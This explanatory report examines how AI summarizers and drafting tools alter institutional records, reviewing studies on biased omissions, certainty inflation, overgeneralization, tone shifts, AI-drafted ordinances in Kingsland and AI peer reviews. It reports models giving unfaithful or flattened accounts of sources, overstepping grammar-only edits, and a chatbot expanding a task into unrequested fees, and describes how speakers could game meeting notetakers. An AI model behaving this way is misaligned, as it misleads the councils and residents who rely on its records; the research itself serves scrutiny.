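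In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), AI agents played lawmakers from six Swiss parties and debated 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. AI-written statements of at most 200 tokens (about 150 words) generally covered more of the range of opinion within a party than the party's own press release did. But press releases are a weak baseline because they are meant to make a party look united, and the range of opinion was itself simulated.

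*ARC* (2025) measured how many of the important arguments in a long document survive in its summary. On the full set of legal opinions, the best model scored 0.73 out of 1 and human experts scored 0.98. On scientific articles, the best model's summaries came close to the human ones. The legal result may exaggerate the gap between the model and the experts, because the test seems to use the experts' own summaries to identify the important arguments.

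None of these studies had a clerk and a model minute the same meeting, so they don't show which would record more of the dissent. They do suggest that the instructions matter. A system designed to respond to critics gave minority views generous weight, while models that simply summarized a set of comments gave those views less weight than others.

### Changing only the person

A summary can also treat people unequally even when nobody disagrees. Many institutional records describe someone who needs a service, and a model might describe the same needs differently for a man and a woman. Researchers test for this by taking a record, changing only the person's sex, age or background, and having the same model summarize both versions. Because nothing else in the record changes, a consistent difference across many pairs must come from the model.

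Rickman (2025), of the London School of Economics, did this with real records in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. The records were descriptions of older people's care needs, each 200 to 500 words long, that social workers at a London council wrote between 2010 and 2020. Rickman left out texts about domestic violence and texts that wouldn't make sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. That left 617 pairs of original and sex-swapped texts. Four models summarized both texts in every pair at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's BART and Google's T5 date from 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma date from 2024.

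Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women in tone, topics or choice of words, but BART's and T5's showed some. In one case, BART's summary for a woman added that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", while its summary for a man whose case was otherwise identical left this out.

Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries used about 5 percent more physical health words and about 8 percent more mental health words for men than for women. The frequency of some individual words differed much more, as the table shows.

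| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for women | Uses for men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

"Text" is common because Gemma often began a woman's summary with phrases like "The text describes", while a man's summary went straight to his condition. "Despite" often introduced a remark that a woman was managing well in spite of her health. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Nearly all of this came from omission and vaguer wording. Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million checks.

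Differences like these could affect who gets care, because managers use such records to judge how urgent a case is. A manager who repeatedly reads "health complications" in a woman's file has less reason to act quickly. Rickman didn't test the effect on actual decisions, though, and an in-person assessment might correct some false impressions. Both newer models were also small and from 2024. Llama 3 had corrected the spelling in the original texts and written the swapped versions, which might have helped it summarize them consistently.

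LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) says that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers. That figure is for language models in general, not Gemma specifically. One model showed large differences and another showed none, so a council can't infer much about its own tool from either result and would have to run the test on the model it uses.

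A larger swap test found almost no bias in summaries. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with the Dutch employment and benefits agency to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. They invented 70 requests, such as for a mortgage, a visa or parole, each with arguments for and against. They varied the applicant's age, sex and background, and either stated the sex and background or implied them with a name. After a model summarized a request, a script hid the personal details, and the model decided from the summary whether to approve the request. The decisions hardly changed with the applicant. The only significant difference involved age, for GPT-3.5 in English, and it may have been due to chance.

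When the same models decided on the original requests, they were clearly biased and tended to favor women, younger applicants and African-Americans. The largest gap appeared when GPT-4o answered in Dutch on the ten requests where its answer wasn't nearly certain. Its average probability of answering yes was 19 percentage points higher for applicants described as African-American than for those described as European-American. A tool that adds a recommendation to a case summary could therefore introduce a bias that the summary alone doesn't have.

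The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Huijzer and Chen's requests averaged 120 words, so the models had little to leave out, while Rickman's texts were at least 200 words long. They also measured different things. Starting a summary with "The text describes" would count as a difference in word use but probably wouldn't change a decision, whereas replacing three diagnoses with "health complications" might.

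In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), Subbiah, Mian and colleagues had three small open models summarize parts of 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans told their life stories. The differences by race and gender were mostly small, and some could reflect how the interviewees spoke. The researchers also gave the models the same interviews with and without a sentence stating the person's race and gender. When this sentence identified a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his values.

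Psychology researchers who knew the interviews read eight of them alongside the summaries and repeatedly noticed that the models skipped or played down painful events. The summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and those of another never mentioned the sexual abuse that a woman had described at length. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models avoid the subject. If so, case notes about abuse would be particularly at risk, since a model could skip the event that the file was opened to record.

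Summaries can also leave out which group a finding applies to. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) compared AI summaries of medical studies with published reviews of the same studies. The AI summaries kept fewer age details for research on adults than for research on children or older people. A reader who can't tell that a treatment was tested only on adults might give it to a child. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age group, because the studies differed in other ways too, and the models were small or old.

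### Speaking to the notetaker

People who know that software will write the record may change how they talk. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this AI summarization optimization, after the search engine optimization that websites use to rank higher. They expect some people to use phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", keep their statements short, repeat them, and speak early or when the meeting changes topic. Many AI notetakers organize summaries under headings such as "Key Takeaways", so a remark that echoes a heading may be more likely to appear under it. Speakers can also contrast the point they prefer with an unwelcome one, as in "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun."

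Evron and Schneier argue only that people could do this. They report no test in a real meeting and no case of anyone succeeding. They write that research confirms the weakness, but the studies they describe are about related matters. Those studies found that some summarization models favor sentences that sound like a summary, that models rely too much on the beginning of news articles, and that they can mistake text in a document for an instruction. The evidence on position is mixed, as the deliberation study shows. Repetition seems a more plausible route, since common opinions did better than rare ones in that study, but nobody there was repeating a point to influence a model.

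In a simple, direct test, researchers could take a meeting transcript, change one objection from "the last bus leaves at seven" to "the key takeaway is that the last bus leaves at seven", and summarize both versions many times. If summaries of the second version kept the objection more often, that would show the added phrase helped it survive. Repeating the test with different speakers and positions would show how large the effect is and who can exploit it.

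People have long spoken with the minutes in mind, and councillors sometimes ask a clerk to note their dissent. But everyone in the room can hear that request, and a human clerk can recognize an attempt to rewrite the discussion. "Key takeaway" sounds like ordinary office speech, so colleagues may not notice that the speaker is using it to influence the software. Reid could use the technique too, but people who know how the tool works would benefit most, and they may not be the junior staff whom an impartial machine was supposed to help.

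Some of the proposed defenses could make things worse for dissenters. Evron and Schneier mention software that gives repeated content less weight, which would stop one person from flooding the record. They also mention weighting remarks by the speaker's role, discounting attention-getting phrases and favoring consensus. Each of these last three could count against a junior employee who disagrees with everyone else and says, "I want my objection on the record."

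## How paraphrase changes certainty and framing

A summary can weaken Reid's objection by making it sound more certain. If it turns Reid's "may" into a prediction that people who work late will be unable to get to Park Road, anyone who knows a late worker with a car could dismiss the objection as wrong.

The meaning of minutes depends heavily on small words like "may". The table gives four sentences that could appear in Eastmere's minutes and a fluent paraphrase of each.

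| Original wording | Paraphrase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Some people who work late may not be able to get there." | "People who work late will be unable to get there." | A possible problem for some people became a certain one for all of them |
| "The move is subject to a satisfactory fire inspection." | "The move will follow a fire inspection." | The building no longer has to pass |
| "Some members felt that Park Road was the safer site." | "Park Road is the safer site." | An opinion became a fact |
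| "Officers must report the result by 30 June." | "Officers aim to report the result by 30 June." | A duty became an intention |

The second change could be the most expensive, because an officer who reads that the move "will follow" an inspection might book the removal vans for the day after it, whatever the inspection finds.

All four paraphrases have the right places, people and dates, so they might pass a check for invented facts. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) includes typical instructions for judging whether a summary is faithful. Under these instructions, a sentence can leave out specific details or use broader terms as long as it maintains the original information. That is reasonable for most summaries, but a judge could easily treat "people who work late" as a broader term for "some people who work late".

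### Measuring a change in certainty

The most detailed study of this problem is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They define certainty distortion as a meaningful change in expressed certainty when a model rewrites a text whose meaning it should preserve. If *c* is the certainty of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, the change for one rewrite is

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

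If Reid's sentence scored 0.5 for certainty and the paraphrase 0.9, δ would be 0.4. δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more confident than the source and negative when it sounds less confident. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero, so it measures how often certainty changes, not by how much. Dividing the share of rewrites with a positive δ by the share with a negative δ gives the ratio of inflation to deflation.

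The researchers found that software could not reliably score one text at a time, so they used an LLM judge, a language model that compares texts in place of people. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, received each source and its rewrite without labels and rated which one presented its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory answers as a tie. Auditors can use similar paired comparisons on real records.

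To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, each judging which sentence sounded more certain in 20 of them. They agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more human reader.

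Some of the measured distortion is probably noise. In an early test on 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, the judge found a difference in 13, nine of them toward greater certainty.

### How often models change certainty, and in which direction

The main tests used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them hedged and half confident. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times journalist might, and put the X-ray sentences into plain language for patients. The prompts were short, like those an ordinary user might write. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

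| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these changes were slight. If only the "clearly" answers count, the rates for news rewriting fall to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent.

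Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Of every 100 news rewrites by Claude Haiku 4.5, about 50 sounded more confident than the source, 25 less confident and 25 the same. In one X-ray example, a radiologist had written that the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning near the upper limit of normal. The rewrite was "The heart is a normal size." A doctor who compared the rewrite with next year's scan might not realize that the heart had been close to the limit.

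GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were exceptions, raising and lowering certainty about equally often in the scientific sentences. On X-ray reports, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama raised it only 0.6 times as often as it lowered it. A council therefore can't assume that its own tool leans toward confidence, or that a tool balanced on one kind of text will be balanced on another.

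Cautious sentences, which in minutes are often warnings, are the most likely to change in certainty when a model paraphrases them. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific sentences and lowered it in 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. Hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than confident ones do, but the two groups were the same size, so this alone wouldn't explain the difference.

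People also change certainty when they rewrite. Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on the published news versions of the scientific findings and found distortion in 23.9 percent, about half the rate of the best of the five models. They caution that this isn't a controlled comparison. The journalists may have had more context, such as the full paper, and had their own editorial aims. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

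### Whole documents and larger models

The models distorted certainty less often when they worked on whole documents. The researchers had them paraphrase or summarize 500 academic abstracts, and paraphrase or simplify the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge matched claims in each output to the source before comparing their certainty. It found distortion in 15.0 to 24.8 percent of the matched claims from abstracts and in 2.0 to 5.0 percent of the sentences from X-ray reports. In the abstracts, the models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it.

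Minutes with 30 claims would contain about one altered claim at a rate of 3 percent and six at 20 percent.

The lower figures are only partly reassuring. They don't count claims that a rewrite drops altogether as distortion, because there is nothing to match. Most sentences in an X-ray report are also plain observations with no hedge to lose, such as "The right lung is clear", whereas the sample for the single-sentence test was deliberately half hedged. The researchers also haven't yet compared the document-level judge with human readers.

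Larger models help in some cases. In news rewriting, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the level of certainty in 74.8 percent of its rewrites, compared with 55.7 percent for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. The full GPT-5.4, however, did so in 46.1 percent, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 nano. Its changes also went mostly in the opposite direction, lowering certainty in about 31 percent of its news rewrites and raising it in 15 percent. In X-ray paraphrasing, Claude Opus 4.7 was hardly better than Haiku, and GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4.

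### Asking a model to preserve certainty

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to change how certain the text is. Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific sentences by adding instructions, one after another, to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the original degree of certainty.

With all three instructions in place, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news rewrites. The first two instructions cut increases and decreases in certainty by similar proportions, so increases remained more common. Only the instruction about certainty made the two roughly equal.

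At the average rates for the plain prompt, an archive of 1,000 news-style rewrites would contain about 397 that sound more confident than their sources and 246 that sound less confident, so the archive as a whole would sound too confident. With all three instructions, about 419 would still differ from their sources, but the increases and decreases would roughly cancel out, giving someone who studied the whole archive a fairer impression of how certain people had been. A reader who opened a single file would still have about a four in ten chance of reading a sentence that was more or less certain than the original, and couldn't tell which it was.

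The balance is also an average over five models, and a council normally uses one. That tool could still lean either way, and the lean can grow if the tool later rewrites its own text. The researchers suggest having software compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that change the certainty. They didn't test this, but it addresses individual errors, most of which the prompt didn't fix.

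### Claims that become too broad

A paraphrase can also extend a claim to more people, places or times than the source did. "Three residents said that the bus was late in December" might become "The bus is late". In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) count such a change as an overgeneralization. They looked for three kinds of broad claim in 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts: statements about a whole group without a qualifier such as a number or "some", results in the present tense instead of the past, and recommendations where the source only described a finding.

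Of 100 medical journal abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first after a simple request and then after a request telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

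Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they didn't test this explanation. Because an instruction that sounds sensible can backfire, institutions have reason to test it before relying on it.

The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. The experts may be unusually careful, since press officers and marketing staff have more reason to exaggerate.

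Changing "was associated" to "is associated" is enough to make a claim count as broad, though Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that such wording is often harmless. It can still mislead, because a statement like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" doesn't specify "some" or "most", and Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that different audiences may interpret such statements differently. Minutes have some protection, since by custom they report in the past tense what a meeting heard or agreed. Peters and Chin-Yee propose requiring the past tense in scientific summaries, among other remedies.

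These models date from March 2025 or earlier. In the closest test of newer models, which used academic abstracts, Belem and colleagues also found that increases in certainty far outnumbered decreases. However, a model can preserve certainty well and breadth badly, or the reverse. Llama 3.3 overgeneralized the most in the 2025 study but was roughly balanced when it rewrote single scientific sentences. Claude models were among the most careful about breadth in 2025, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest distortion rates in news rewriting.

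The studies disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad claims at temperature 0, the least random setting, and recommend it for important work. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting distorted certainty more, mostly by making claims sound more certain. An institution that lowered the temperature to keep claims narrow might therefore make them sound more confident.

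### Changes in tone

Alessa and colleagues also measured framing shifts, using the same news interviews and product reviews they used to test position effects. A language model labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted any difference between the two labels as a framing change. They found one in about 22 percent of the summaries, all of them by older models. Some of these changes may only reflect borderline texts that could have received either label.

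Depending on the model, 9 to 13 percent of the interview summaries turned a negative interview neutral, and 7 to 9 percent turned a neutral one negative. These were the two most common changes for the interviews, and in a large archive they would partly cancel out. Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare. The pattern was clearer for the product reviews, where every model's most common change was from positive to neutral.

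Newer models can also change the tone of a text when asked only to edit it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their own drafts after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to grammar corrections only.

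The students' revisions typically changed the amount of emotional language by less than 5 percent. When asked for general revisions, the models used 37 to 54 percent more positive words and 24 to 38 percent more negative ones. The feedback doesn't explain these changes, since they were even larger without it. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed 31 to 56 percent of the pronouns. In a case note, that could remove the "she said" or "I saw" that shows whose account it is.

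One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the student's reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and made the conclusion firmer by removing "perhaps". A clerk who used a model to tidy up approved minutes could easily miss changes like these.

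In a separate experiment, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to GPT-4o mini. Those who used it heavily were about 69 percent more likely to produce a neutral essay than people without access. But they chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

### Why models change certainty and tone

One proposed cause is genre. Science journalism tends to use confident language, so a model trained on it may write "Scientists have discovered" where the source had "These studies provide evidence". This fits the high distortion rates for news rewriting and the low rates for X-ray reports, a genre with its own conventions for expressing doubt. But the models also often changed the certainty of scientific sentences when they only had to paraphrase them, and in news rewriting they changed it more often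 than the journalists had.

Shortening is another cause of added certainty, since "may" and "it appears that" are easy to cut. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more confident. But even when news rewrites were within one word of the source's length, several models raised certainty in about half of them. A council that allowed longer minutes would probably reduce the problem but not solve it.

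Training may also reward confidence, because developers usually train a model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and people may prefer the one that sounds more decisive. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* quotes the suggestion that users involved in this training favor answers that seem helpful and widely applicable. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that human preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty when models answered questions. Nobody has shown that this preference causes distortion in rewriting, though, and it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.4 tends to lower certainty when it rewrites news.

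The best evidence that preference training can make rewriting less faithful comes from a different problem, summarizing a claim that the model treats as false or harmful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally accept in one version and contradicted it in the other. The researchers then compared how often a model's summaries reported each claim faithfully.

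Every model did worse on the contradictory version, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting only two-thirds of those claims faithfully. Tülu 3 70B, an open model, had a gap of 4.2 points before preference training and 31.2 points after it. In another experiment, the researchers changed the training examples so that the faithful summary counted as the better answer. This cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which is strong evidence that the examples contribute to the problem.

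These results suggest that a model's prior beliefs affect how it rewrites a text, but Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link when they asked models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim. The answers didn't predict whether certainty would rise or fall. The findings are compatible because most published findings don't contradict what a model firmly believes. Zahraei and colleagues likewise found almost no gap on historical, political and moral questions with no settled answer. Prior beliefs probably matter for a few claims that look plainly wrong to a model, and much less for ordinary hedges.

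None of these studies tested minutes or policies, so applying the results to them takes judgment. Councils mostly discuss local matters, such as a bus timetable or the state of one building, and a model's training is unlikely to favour one claim about these over another. In that respect minutes resemble X-ray reports, which had the lower distortion rates. But councillors hedge more loosely than radiologists, with phrases like "I'm not sure that'll work", and a summary shortens a meeting far more than these rewrites shortened a sentence.

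Prior belief is more likely to matter in summaries of public comments. Suppose a resident tells the Eastmere committee that a phone mast beside the school causes cancer. The minutes should record the claim, whether or not it is true. When Zahraei and colleagues gave models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, 37 to 46 percent of the summaries were unfaithful, most often because they weakened the claim. The researchers counted an accurate summary followed by a separate note of disagreement as faithful. A clerk could likewise record the resident's words and then the officers' reply.

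## What AI brings into policies and ordinances

A clerk who suspects that AI-written minutes have changed a resident's words can check the recording, but a policy that a model drafts from a short prompt has no comparable record to check. The prompt specifies a few points and the model fills in the rest, such as whom the policy covers, what staff must do and who can grant exceptions. It usually uses wording that is common in similar documents, which may be sensible but which nobody at the institution chose.

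Suppose an Eastmere officer types "Write a night shelter policy for Eastmere Council." The table shows four questions the prompt leaves open and how a model might answer them.

| Question | What the draft might say | What the model couldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| When must people arrive? | "Guests must arrive by 9 p.m." | Some of them work until ten |
| What must they bring? | "Guests must show photo identification." | Several regular guests have none |
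| How long can they stay? | "Stays are limited to 28 nights." | The council has never wanted a limit |
| Who can make exceptions? | "The shelter manager may waive any requirement." | The committee keeps such decisions for itself |

The arrival time would exclude the late workers Reid was worried about. Yet a tester couldn't count any of these answers as an invention, as they could with a summary, because the prompt doesn't contradict them. A more useful question for a drafted policy is whether anyone with the authority to decide a point did so.

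### The Kingsland transcripts

The best-documented real case comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used to help write laws. Some governments refused and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent his entire ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

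One session produced an anti-discrimination policy under Title VI, the federal law that bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Wilkins's *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Spell simply told the chatbot to write a Title VI policy for the City of Kingsland. The city passed the policy four days later and changed only the contact details, according to the AI Governance Institute's account of the investigation, *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

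Spell gave ChatGPT more material for an ordinance on data centers. He pasted in rules proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final text, including the standards for water and noise. Before the council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026, one member said they didn't know who had put it together but called it "really good work".

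Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that Kingsland's ordinance restricted large data centers to light and "heavy industrial" zones, although the city has no heavy industrial district. The ordinance also let the city manager waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. Giving an official that power is a political choice, because it moves a decision away from the council.

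Some of this may have come from DeKalb's text rather than from the model. News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) lists a minimum distance of 500 feet between data centers and residential zones, the same as in an earlier DeKalb draft. People copied other places' laws long before ChatGPT, and an official doing this by hand could also have left in a zone that didn't exist. But that official would have had to go through the document to replace the names, and would have had some chance of noticing the zone.

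A third case, reported in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026), shows how a model can widen a task. Spell was working on rules about backflow, the flow of dirty water back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution on fees, then to write a guide for staff, and Spell answered "yes" each time. The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. It included a $25 annual registration fee that the water superintendent said should have been a one-time charge, and another fee that the superintendent didn't recognize.

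Nobody told the council before it voted that AI had written the texts, and the city had no written policy on AI. Spell says that every ordinance receives human review and that the city will use a ChatGPT draft unedited if it meets the need. Using such a draft is reasonable. An unchanged text doesn't prove that nobody read it, and a careful lawyer might find nothing to correct in a standard Title VI policy. The fees are harder to defend, since the employee who runs the water system could have spotted them. Any review that took place either didn't include that employee or didn't use what the employee knew.

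Disclosure would have helped here. Council members who believe an official wrote each clause can reasonably assume the official had a reason for it. If they know a model wrote the clauses, they have more cause to ask where a fee or waiver came from.

Some of Kingsland's problems did not come from drafting. The council held no public hearing on the data center rules. Transformer reported that Georgia law requires one for zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that it may not have been necessary. After learning of the omission in April, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword an email "without sound[ing] like we broke the law", so the shift in framing came at a person's request. The city later apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, and the council eventually rescinded it.

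Kingsland is one city with one unusually open official, so it can't show how common any of this is. Spell also used a free account, which limits access to the most advanced models. A better model with access to the city's zoning code might well have caught the missing district, but it couldn't have determined whether the council wanted its manager to be able to waive the cooling rule.

### An accusation without transcripts

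A dispute in Fulton County, also in Georgia, shows how hard it is to establish AI authorship without such logs. In September 2026, Commissioner Dana Barrett said that colleagues had used AI to write all or part of four items on the county's agenda. According to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026), Commissioner Marvin Arrington Jr. had introduced three of them, including a policy on public comment and a plan to dissolve the ethics board. Commissioner Bob Ellis introduced the fourth, a revision of the ethics code. Barrett's evidence came from GPTZero, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Arrington replied that Barrett "mistakes a software-generated probability for proof".

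DiRienzo (2026), in *Should officials use AI to write laws?*, also covers the argument, so the dispute is well established, but the AI authorship is not. Arrington is right that a detector's score falls short of proof. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite a test of five detectors on about 50,000 reviews of scientific papers, in which the detectors often classed human-written text as AI-written when a model had only polished it. A commissioner who made every decision in an ordinance and then asked a chatbot to tidy the prose could therefore get the same result as one who had a chatbot write it from a one-line prompt.

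### Writing with a model and editing with one

Officials often use AI to polish their writing, and this is not always harmless. Two public broadcasters requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington State. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes most of the logs as mundane, with many employees asking ChatGPT to improve the tone of their emails. One employee in Everett wanted a letter in the mayor's voice to be "a little more collaborative and less aggressive".

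Abdulhai and colleagues studied both heavy and light use of AI in an experiment where people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available. Of the 55, 28 had the model generate less than 40 percent of their text, and 12 of those refused to let it write any. The other 27 relied on it heavily. The 69 percent rise in neutral essays is the difference between these 27 and the 45 who had no access.

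Because the 27 chose to rely on the model, it would be fairer to compare all 55 with the 45 people without AI. If the heavy users just had weaker opinions, the other 28 would be more opinionated than average, and the 55 together would write neutral essays about as often as the people without AI. If the model made essays more neutral, the 55 together would still be more neutral, though by less than 69 percent.

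The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people without AI did, but both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. If officials react the same way, their satisfaction with a draft is weak evidence that it says what they would have said. The lighter users' essays resembled those written without AI, so asking a model for facts or criticism seems to carry less risk than letting it write.

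The researchers also measured how far each revision moved the meaning of the 86 student essays from 2021. They turned every draft into an embedding, the same kind of number list that Alessa and colleagues used to compare summaries with their sources, and reduced each list to two numbers so they could plot it. An arrow from the first draft to the second shows how far the essay moved and in which direction. The students' own revisions produced short arrows that pointed in many directions. The models' general revisions produced longer arrows that all pointed roughly the same way, toward an area of the plot where no student's essay had been.

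Even the instruction "Revise this essay for grammar" produced some movement in this common direction, partly because the model usually also received the expert's feedback on the essay, which included advice about claims, evidence and reasoning. Without the feedback, the average shift fell by about two-thirds, from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of the apparent overreach in grammar editing was therefore probably the model acting on that advice. In the edit that reversed a student's reason for doubting self-driving cars, Claude also added a claim unrelated to grammar, that tension would last "until production costs are reduced".

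The results for "minimal edits" should be read with similar caution. The prompt for that condition was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so the large loss of pronouns is the effect of a rewrite rather than a light correction. A clerk who wants only the commas fixed should say so in the prompt and leave old comments out of it.

Even a clean instruction doesn't prevent every unintended change. A human editor changes only the words that need correcting, but a language model normally writes the whole text out again, so it can replace correct words with more common ones. An awkward sentence may also have two possible meanings, and correcting its grammar forces the model to pick one. One pass may do little damage, but the changes can accumulate in a policy that goes through many.

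Embedding distance is a crude measure of changes in meaning because it also responds to style. An essay's embedding can move a long way when the essay becomes more formal, even if its argument stays the same, so the models' arrows may point in a common direction partly because the models share a style. The opposite error, missing a change in meaning, matters more for ordinances. "The operator must test the water" and "The operator may test the water" differ by one word, and their embeddings are likely to be close, but only the first creates a duty. The reversed sentence about self-driving cars is more convincing evidence of changed meaning, but it and the researchers' other examples show only that this happens, not how often.

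### Peer reviews at two conferences

Besides students' essays, Abdulhai and colleagues studied writing that institutions use to make decisions. Large scientific conferences choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers score each paper and explain its strengths and weaknesses. The team analyzed about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, detection software classed one review as fully human-written and the other as fully AI-written.

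According to the paper's abstract, the AI reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in its results section, 4.43 and 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, differ by only 0.3. If one of a submission's four reviews were AI-written, that gap would raise the submission's average score by less than 0.1.

The differences in what reviewers criticized were larger. A language model identified up to three weaknesses in each review. The table shows the share of reviews that mentioned each weakness, converted from the paper's figures.

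| Weakness | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Poor comparison with other methods | 26% | 21% |
| Unclear | 14% | 6% |
| Badly written or presented | 12% | 4% |
| May not hold in other settings | 11% | 18% |
| Needs too much computing | 7% | 11% |
| May not work at a larger scale | 3% | 7% |

If the pattern is real, it reduced the weight of clarity in the conference's criteria, though no conference chair decided to make that change. A model's clauses can change a city's rules in the same way.

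The pattern varies between studies, though. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had three models review 300 papers from the same conference. Complaints about poor comparisons were more common in the models' reviews, while complaints about computing costs were more common in the human ones. Both results are the reverse of those in the table. The two studies probably used different models or prompts and sorted complaints into categories differently. It seems safe to conclude that AI reviews stress different things from human ones, but not that they always stress the same things.

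### Whether selection explains the higher scores

Abdulhai and colleagues compared two reviews of the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the higher scores in AI reviews. But reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Those who used it may have been busier, less expert or more generous, and might have given higher scores without it.

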